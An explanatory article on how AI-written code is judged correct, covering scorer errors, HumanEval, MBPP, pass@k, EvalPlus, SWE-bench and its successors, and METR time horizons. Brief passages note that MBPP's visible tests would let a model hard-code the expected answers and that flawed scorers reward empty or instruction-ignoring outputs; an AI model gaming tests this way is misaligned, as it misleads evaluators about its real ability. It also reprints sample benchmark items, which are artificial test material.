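# Measuring whether AI-written code works, and how long a task AI can complete

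## What counts as correct code, and what task length measures

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary English. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The usual result is the percentage of tasks a system solves. Since 2025, researchers have also reported the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured in the hours the task would take a skilled person.

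Both figures depend on first judging whether the system's code is correct. "Correct" can mean several things, some much weaker than others.

### From code that parses to code that people will keep

Suppose that someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this in the programming language Python:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
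    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. Python counts positions from zero, and the double slash divides and drops the remainder. For a list of three numbers, the function therefore returns the second element, at position 1.

At the lowest level, code parses if its text obeys the grammar of the language. This code would not parse without the closing bracket on its last line. Code compiles if a translator can turn it into instructions that a machine can carry out. In Python this adds little to parsing, but a Java compiler also checks types, and would reject a function that was declared to return a number but returned text. Code that compiles may still fail to run. If the model had written `sort(numbers)` instead of `sorted(numbers)`, the function would have compiled but crashed the first time it was called, because Python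 has no built-in function named `sort`.

The version above runs, so the next level is passing its tests. A unit test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. This function passes every test with an odd-length list, because these lists have exactly one middle element when sorted. It returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but the median is 2.5.

We can call that answer wrong only if we have a specification, a statement in words or logic of what a program should do. The Python documentation's *statistics* page, for example, specifies that the median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two, and that an empty list produces an error called StatisticsError. Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification requires on every permitted input, not just that it compiles or runs.

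| Input | What the function does | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | returns 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 2, 4] | returns 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | returns 3 | 2.5 |
| [ ] (empty list) | crashes with an IndexError | StatisticsError |

An even-length list exposes the fault only if its two middle values differ, so a test using [1, 2, 2, 4] would miss it. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) includes a worked example that would expose it, with input [1, 3, 2, 5] and expected answer 2.5. The function above returns 3 for that input.

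Whether code is correct also depends on which specification applies. The Python documentation separately defines a "low median", the smaller of the two middle values, and a "high median", the larger. The model's function returns the high median for every non-empty list, so code that is wrong for the ordinary median would be right, except on empty lists, if the high median were wanted. A request for "the middle value" does not specify which median is meant. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found this kind of vagueness in widely used benchmarks. Task descriptions often left out which inputs were permitted or how to treat exceptional cases, so a capable model could interpret a task differently from the people who wrote its tests.

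Even with a clear specification, tests check only a sample of the possible inputs. There are 100 million lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 99, and a median function must also handle lists of five or five thousand. Liu and colleagues name formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers any input, as the ideal, but they think a verifier that could handle arbitrary problems is too hard to build. Benchmarks mostly fall back on tests, and "correct" has come to mean passing them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a program as functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests, arguing that human developers judge code the same way. That is a reasonable working rule, but the median function can satisfy it and still fail the stricter definition, which is the one that matters to a user with a list of four numbers.

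Code that meets its specification must also be acceptable to the people who will maintain it. Suppose the model fixes its function to average the two middle values and raise the right error on an empty list. A reviewer may still reject it because Python's standard library already has a median function, and a second one would also need maintaining. Maintainers apply a different standard from functional correctness, not just a stricter one. They reject correct code if it is redundant or hard to read, and they also accept code with bugs that nobody has noticed.

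### The scorer's part in a score

A scorer is the procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. *Scorers*, part of the manual for the UK government's AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists several forms, including a program that extracts an answer and checks it, a measure of text similarity, and a second language model that acts as judge. For code, the scorer is most often a test suite, but it can also be a proof checker or a human reviewer.

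Scorers err in two directions. A false pass is wrong work that the scorer accepts, as when tests that use only odd-length lists accept the median function. In a real case reported by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order, but its last step converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The function passed all of the benchmark's original tests.

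A false failure is correct work that the scorer rejects. Many benchmarks run hidden tests, which the AI system does not see, on the submitted code. If the description of the median task specifies only "an error" for an empty list, a function that raises Python's general-purpose ValueError is correct, but a hidden test that requires StatisticsError will fail it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes similar cases. One scorer penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Another benchmark had tasks that required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests depended on a particular location. Sometimes the benchmark's own model answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues found a reference solution for checking dates that treated 31 December 1999 as invalid because it lacked a pair of brackets.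 Any scorer that compares submissions with this solution on that date will reject correct code.

A benchmark score is therefore a joint result of the AI system and the scorer. Let c be the share of attempts that are truly correct, f the share of correct attempts that the scorer rejects, and p the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then

measured score = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)p.

A scorer can rank a worse system above a better one if it accepts more of the worse system's wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, system A gets 60% of tasks right and the scorer accepts 10% of its wrong answers, while system B gets 50% right and the scorer accepts 40% of its wrong answers. If the scorer rejects no correct answers, A scores 64% and B scores 70%. The same test suite can accept such different shares of wrong answers because systems make different mistakes, and B's may be of a kind the tests don't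 detect. As systems improve, the scorer's errors on correct answers matter more relative to its errors on wrong ones. A system that is always right has no wrong answers to accept, but it will still score only 95% if the scorer rejects 5% of correct work.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a positive verdict is given only when the task succeeded, and a negative one only when it did not. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper gives τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and other businesses, as an example of a benchmark that lacks task validity. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right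 response is to recognise this and refuse. A program that returned nothing was counted as successful on those tasks, although it had no knowledge of ticket rules.

Measured accuracy also depends on how an evaluator treats scoring failures. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of four attempts, in which one answer is correct, one is incorrect, one attempt crashes during scoring, and one gets a reply from a judging model that the software cannot interpret. The institute's software excludes the last two and reports an accuracy of 50%. An evaluator who counted them as incorrect would report 25%.

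### Why benchmarks run the code

Early evaluations of generated code often compared its text with a reference solution instead of running it. They commonly used BLEU, a score introduced for machine translation in 2002. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words in a candidate also occur in the reference, and it penalizes candidates that are too short. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that BLEU can give incorrect code a high score. In one of its examples, a function computes the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable, and it scores 95.47 out of 100.

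Their replacement is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU with extra weight on keywords + γ·syntax match + δ·data-flow match.

The syntax match compares the grammatical trees of the two programs, and the data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value. The data-flow match does catch the wrong variable in the mean function. Ren and colleagues also found that CodeBLEU agreed better than BLEU with programmers' ratings of code. But CodeBLEU still measures resemblance. Changing the 2 in the median function to a 3 would not affect the shape of the tree or the flow of values, but the function would pick an element about a third of the way along the list.

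Scoring code by its resemblance to a reference also penalises correct programs that are written differently. A correct median function that calls the standard library shares almost no text with a reference that sorts by hand. This was Chen and colleagues' main objection, since a great many different programs can behave identically, and they found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Ren and colleagues argued against running the code on practical grounds, because it requires a suitable compiler and computing resources for every language. Most evaluations nevertheless now judge a program by whether it passes all its test cases, according to the critical review *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), which credits Kulal and colleagues with the change.

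### Agents, scaffolds and human time

A model can write a single function in one reply. For larger jobs, evaluators use agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can edit files, run commands and react to the results. The software that provides the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. Anthropic also calls it the agent harness, and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The same model may do better or worse in another scaffold, so an agent's score depends on the model, the scaffold and the scorer. Evaluators also need to separate what an agent reports from what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

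Percentage scores are hard to compare across the very different kinds of work that agents do. Writing half of a set of three-line functions correctly is a different achievement from completing half of a set of repairs to a large program, and it is unclear how to rank either against finding a security hole. Human time offers a common scale. Each task is measured by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, or by an estimate of how long they would take. The median function might take a programmer a few minutes, while fixing a fault spread across several files might take an afternoon.

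This scale can measure AI systems as well as tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements, called time horizons, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR's statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

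A two-hour time horizon at the 50% level means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent works unattended, and the agent may finish much sooner. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, some of which an agent always completes and others it never does.

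The skilled person in the definition knows the trade but not the project, as METR suggests a new hire or a freelance contractor would. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might need far less than two hours for a two-hour task. The task must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon on them does not imply a two-hour horizon on every kind of office work.

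A time horizon still depends on a scorer, because it summarises many verdicts of success or failure, each attached to a task of known human time. If the tests for the median task contain only odd-length lists, the faulty function is recorded as a success on a task that takes a person a few minutes. False passes on longer tasks would raise the horizon in the same way, and false failures lower it. Anthropic describes several tasks in METR's suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost marks and did worse than models that ignored them.

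## Unit tests on single functions

The simplest way to test generated code by running it is to ask a model for one function and run a few unit tests on it. HumanEval, a benchmark released in 2021, helped make this a standard way to report how well a model writes code. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built it to evaluate Codex, a family of language models with extra training on public Python code.

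### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

HumanEval has 164 Python problems. For each one, the model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and arguments, and a docstring (a short description of what the function should do, usually with a few examples). The model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 12, because 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. The largest Codex model solved this problem in 17% of attempts. It succeeded 90% of the time when it only had to add one to every number in a list, and 0.5% when it had to unscramble an encoded string.

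Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because solutions to many existing exercises were already on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, and Codex was trained on a large share of that code.

The evaluation software stops the model when it begins something new, such as a second function. It then runs the first function against the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The attempt succeeds only if the function passes every test, so a function that fails one test scores the same as one that crashes.

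Running a model's code is risky because a faulty or malicious program could damage the machine or send data elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. The sandbox used gVisor, software that imitates the host computer's resources so that programs do not reach the real ones. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

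Two other benchmarks from 2021 used the same principle with different problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Where they came from | What the model writes | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | written by the researchers | one function | varies |
| MBPP | 974 | written by crowdworkers | one function | all three tests |
| APPS | 10,000 | coding competitions | usually a whole program | three |

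*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). For each problem, a crowdworker with basic Python knowledge wrote a short description, a solution and three tests. The prompt includes the tests, so a model could write code that just returns the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues ran the models' solutions on further tests and found that they failed only occasionally. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own code, shows the model only the first test.

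Some MBPP descriptions were vague, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of the problems by hand so that the wording was clear and the tests matched it. These changes raised the same model's score from 63% to 79% on 100 problems that appeared in both the original and edited sets.

APPS was much harder. Most of its problems require a program that reads text input and prints an answer within a time limit. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. Austin and colleagues suspected that competition problems are hard for models partly because their style hides the method needed to solve them, and they wrote MBPP's problems to be more literal.

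### Estimating pass@k

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. Measuring it by generating k solutions for each problem and checking whether any passes gives only a yes or a no per problem, and the total can change a lot from one run to the next.

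Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of samples, n, and counted the number that passed, c. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. Suppose we now pick k of these n samples at random, without picking any sample twice. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failing samples. The share of groups with at least one passing sample is therefore

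pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems. If a problem has fewer than k failing samples, every group of k must include a passing one, so the formula gives 1.

For example, suppose that a model generates 10 samples for a problem and 3 pass. Then

pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

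This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would equal the true pass@k. If one sample passes with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k. The formula computes the fraction of all groups of k samples that contain at least one passing sample. Each group contains one with probability equal to the true pass@k, so that is also the expected fraction.

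Estimating p as c/n and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a result that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83 instead of 0.92. This happens because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upward when k is more than 1, so underestimating p raises the calculated chance of failure by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

As an example of the bias, suppose p is 0.5 and we estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75, from only two samples. Both samples fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

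Chen and colleagues found that some of the bias remained even when the number of samples was more than five times k. A model could therefore seem better just because its developers drew more samples. Sample sizes do vary. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the evaluation of the model StarCoder used 200 samples for openly available models but 20 for models available only through a paid interface.

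Pass@k also depends on how evenly a model's successes are spread across problems. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8%. If its chance of success had been 28.8% on every problem, its pass@10 would have been about 97%. Its measured pass@10 was 46.8%, because it solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

### Choosing one sample

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which sample is right. In the example above, a user who receives five of the ten samples has a 92% chance of having at least one correct program. If the user can't tell which programs are correct and picks one at random, the chance of success is still 30%.

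Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. They compared this with choosing by the model's own probabilities, using Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of problems. The sample with the highest average probability per word or symbol passed for 44.5%. Generating only one sample gave 37.7%, so choosing by probability recovered only a small part of the oracle's advantage.

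A few tests can help more. On APPS, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed the three examples in the problem description. Picking one of the remaining programs solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, more than the 20.2% for which at least one of 100 unfiltered samples was correct. Pass@k is thus closer to real usefulness when users have their own tests than when they would have to read every program.

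Optimising for pass@k can also make individual answers worse. One Codex model did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2, but best on pass@100 at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, so raising it produces more varied attempts, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds.

### EvalPlus and the tests HumanEval lacked

HumanEval has so few tests per problem that wrong programs passed. In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which adds tests automatically, and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+.

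EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, and asks it to suggest difficult ones. Three such prompts produce around 30 "seed" inputs per problem. A language model is useful because some functions accept only inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, which are hard to produce with a simple random generator. But asking ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus uses a cheaper method to generate more inputs from the seeds.

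This method, type-aware mutation, makes a small change to an input based on its type. It raises or lowers a number by one, removes, repeats or alters part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or alters an item in a list. For example, inserting a 7 into [3, 1, 2] creates an even-length list on which the faulty median function fails. Each new input joins the pool, so later changes can build on it. EvalPlus creates about 1,000 additional inputs per problem. Some may be inputs that the function doesn't have to handle, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

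The new inputs come without expected answers, so EvalPlus runs the reference solution on each input and checks whether the model's function returns the same result. It allows small differences between decimal numbers. The time limit is four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

The comparison only works if the reference solution is right, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared them with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the benchmark. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The ten with faulty logic included the date-checking function with the missing brackets, an error that none of HumanEval's original tests had exposed.

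HumanEval+ has 764.1 tests per problem on average. The original has 9.6 by Liu and colleagues' count, or 7.3 if we leave out four problems that use more than 100 random inputs each. Because running hundreds of tests takes time, EvalPlus can also produce a smaller set. It repeatedly keeps the test that meets the most remaining requirements, until the small set meets every requirement that the full set met. There are requirements of three kinds:

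- run every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs
- detect every small bug that the full set detects, from a collection planted deliberately in the reference solution
- reject every wrong program by other models that the full set rejects

The reduced version has 16.1 tests per problem and is almost as strict. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 88.4% on the original tests, 76.2% on the full HumanEval+ and 78.0% on the reduced version. It scored 86.0% on tests chosen only to run every branch, so those tests missed most of the errors that the full set detected. Tests chosen only to reject other models' wrong programs caught far more of them, lowering its score to 78.7%.

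Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all of their scores fell. The largest falls were between 19.3% and 28.9% of the original score, depending on k. CodeLlama-34B, for example, fell from 51.8% to 42.7%, a drop of 9.1 percentage points, or 17.6% of its original score.

The paper also reports that WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two openly available models, were level with or behind ChatGPT on HumanEval but ahead of it on HumanEval+. These rankings come from greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most likely next word or symbol and so produces a single answer. Liu and colleagues also measured pass@1 from random samples for most models, with different results.

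| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, random samples | HumanEval+, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | not measured | not measured |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

The changes in ranking disappear when random samples are used. Phind-CodeLlama was then ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind it on both. The paper's two other examples, between smaller models, disappear too. Even under greedy decoding, WizardCoder-CodeLlama led ChatGPT on HumanEval+ by only two problems out of 164. The fall in scores is much stronger evidence of weak tests than the changes in ranking.

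### Saturation and current uses

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval, leaving only 19 problems unsolved. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are near the highest anyone has achieved and too close together to show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation, although it relies on a 2024 report rather than new scores.

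Their own analysis covers 60 language-model benchmarks of many kinds. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. They count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

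That count depends partly on how uncertainty is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. HumanEval's 164 problems would therefore count as about 13, which makes scores harder to distinguish. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though most moved only to a neighbouring category and the order of the benchmarks changed little. They also found that larger benchmarks tend to be less saturated, which is relevant to a benchmark as small as HumanEval. Even by the ordinary calculation, a score of 95% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

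A saturated benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in evaluation, suggests that such benchmarks may remain useful as a coarse filter but are less reliable for ranking. Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP to check new models, especially smaller ones. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of training models from scratch, includes both, along with EvalPlus. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the pass@k formula for its main measure. It adds CodeBLEU, the text-similarity score, only to track progress during training, when a pass or fail is less informative.

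*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also used HumanEval. Several models wrote code that was correct except for stray characters that Python could not read, so the evaluators removed these characters before running the tests. This makes sense for measuring whether a model can work out the solution, but someone who copied the original code would have got an error.

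Researchers also use HumanEval as a fixed set of problems for experiments. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared 1,968 programs from two models in six set-ups. It used HumanEval so that every set-up would face the same descriptions, tests and running conditions. *MATCH* (2025) used HumanEval problems in four programming languages to check a new method for judging code. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), HumanEval-XL extends the benchmark to 22,080 problems covering 23 human languages and 12 programming languages. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025) evaluates models on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more than 100 extra tests per problem.

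Another approach is to compare how models solve problems that they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave a language model the records of two models' correct solutions and asked it to compare them. The researchers used many such comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder problems. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new model was as good as the average older one. However, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its coding tasks were all for agents, and a single short function leaves less of a record to compare, so it is unclear whether the method would make a benchmark like HumanEval useful again.

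### Small functions and chosen inputs

A pass on HumanEval+ is good evidence that a function handles hundreds of inputs correctly, including many that its author may not have considered. But mutation makes small changes to the seed inputs, so the tests may miss a fault that appears only on a very different input.

The functions are also short. MBPP's reference solutions have a median length of five lines, and crowdworkers had to make each one self-contained. Success at this length may not carry over to longer work. Chen and colleagues tested this by chaining together simple text operations, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut the largest Codex model's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They thought a human programmer who could chain two operations should be able to chain any number. Codex is an old model,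 but the result shows why longer functions need to be tested separately.

These benchmarks usually give the model one attempt with no feedback. Austin and colleagues instead had a person give the model short hints about its mistakes, and the share of problems it solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns of conversation. A single-attempt score doesn't measure this ability to use corrections, which matters to a programmer who works alongside a model.

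The prompt also includes details that a programmer would otherwise have to ask about. One HumanEval problem, reprinted in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), is to return the even digits between two numbers. In one of its examples, the answer for 10 and 14 is an empty list, which implies that "digits" excludes 10, 12 and 14. The prompt also specifies which function to write and what to call it, whereas a developer who gets a bug report for a large program often has to find the faulty file and then fix it without breaking the code that depends on it.

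## Tests on changes to real software projects

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, tests whether an AI system can fix faults and add features in large programs that people already use. Its tasks come from GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository. Users report faults and request features in written posts called issues. A developer with a solution submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned 2,294 merged pull requests into tasks.

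The average task has a 195-word issue and a project with about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files. The human developers' solution adds or removes about 33 lines, so an AI system has to find the right place to make a change as well as write the code.

### From pull request to score

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and edited a test file, since such an edit suggests the developer added tests for the fix. This left 11,407 candidates. They split each candidate into two patches, which are lists of lines to add and remove. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the reference patch contains everything else.

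To find which tests depended on the fix, they ran the tests with only the test patch applied, then again with the reference patch added. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it checks behaviour that the fix introduced. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks that a change doesn't break something that already worked. They dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or failed to install or run.

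The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether an issue counts as resolved often depends on a single test.

The AI system receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the reference patch. Once it has submitted its own patch, the scorer takes these steps:

1. Restore the project to its state before the fix and install it.
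2. Apply the test patch, then the submitted patch. If the submitted patch has formatting errors, try to repair them. A patch that still cannot be applied fails.
3. Run the tests and look up the result of every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. A missing result counts as a failure.
4. Count the task as resolved only if all of these tests passed.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no credit for a partial fix.

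Since mid-2024, SWE-bench's scoring software has run these steps in containers. A container packages a project with the exact versions of the other software it needs, so the tests run the same way on different computers. Without one, a correct patch might fail because the evaluator had the wrong version of Python. Evaluators still have to check that each container works on their own machines. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers only 484 of the 500 tasks in that version of the benchmark, the ones Epoch has validated on its own systems.

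### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that produces documentation from Python code. One of its extensions, napoleon, formats the list of a function's parameters, and a setting controls the format. A user reported in an issue that napoleon did not format the section "Other Parameters" properly when this setting was on. The user also pointed to the code they suspected and included examples that reproduced the fault.

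Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to edit repositories. To make the task easier, they also gave the model the full text of the files that the reference patch changes. The human developers had fixed the problem by making the function for "Other Parameters" check the setting, as the function for ordinary parameters already did.

SWE-Llama found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests turns the setting off, generates documentation and compares it with the expected text. The two did not match, so the scorer recorded a failure.

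This verdict was right because SWE-Llama's patch would have changed the documentation of every project that had turned the setting off. The test checked something users would notice, and any correct fix would have passed it.

### SWE-bench Verified

Other tests in SWE-bench reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noted in an issue that the library ignored a parameter called `copy`, and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the parameter, and the test requires a warning with specific wording, including the version in which `copy` will disappear. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. An agent might reasonably make the parameter work instead, and would then fail the test.

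OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to look for such problems in 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. By this strict rule, 38.3% of tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest to make SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024 with the agreement of the SWE-bench team.

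GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original SWE-bench. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Annotators estimated that only 45 of its 500 tasks would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed tasks that were impossible to pass.

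### SWE-bench Pro and the rise in scores

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor. They worked at Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing AI models. They excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference patch in Pro changes 107 lines in four files. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two changed lines.

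Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects, and most published scores are for these. Scale AI keeps another 858 private so it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. The open-source projects all have licences that restrict commercial reuse, and Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on their code.

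They also tried to keep correct code from failing the tests. Each task has a rewritten description of the problem and a list of requirements based partly on the tests. If the tests call a new function by name, the task description is supposed to include that name. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

Scores on SWE-bench and its successors have risen quickly:

| Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks resolved |
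|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | GPT-4o | 16% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| about August 2025 | Verified | best system | 74.9% |
| September 2025 | Pro, public set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% |
| February 2026 | Verified | best system | 80.9% |
| July 2026 | Pro, public set | best system | 80.3% |

Better models account for only part of this. Claude 2 had to write its patch in one reply, using files that a search program had picked, whereas later systems were agents that could explore the code and run it. In 2024, replacing an early scaffold with a better one raised the share of tasks GPT-4 resolved on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench from 2.7% to 28.3%.

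The size of the rise on Pro depends on the starting point. OpenAI reports that scores went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but Deng and colleagues' table already has Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%. Scores were much lower on the start-ups' commercial code, where GPT-5 resolved 15.7% of tasks, compared with 41.8% of the public ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code, although some of the public projects may also have been in the models' training data.

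### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-benchVerified had slowed. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault that they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

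- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for features that the issue did not mention.
- Another 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI's summary describes the whole 59.4% as problems whose tests reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 54.3% with narrow or wide tests.

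The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems and corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. We cannot apply the higher figure to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures. Some of the other problems may also be faulty, so 16.4% is a minimum. That is well above an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which was confident that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, mainly because three people had checked each task.

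One of the narrow tests is for pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request to include type information in pylint's diagrams. The reference patch happens to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name will fail, because the test file cannot load. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks by searching the test logs for errors caused by missing names, but their filter did not remove this one, and OpenAI's three annotators later missed it too.

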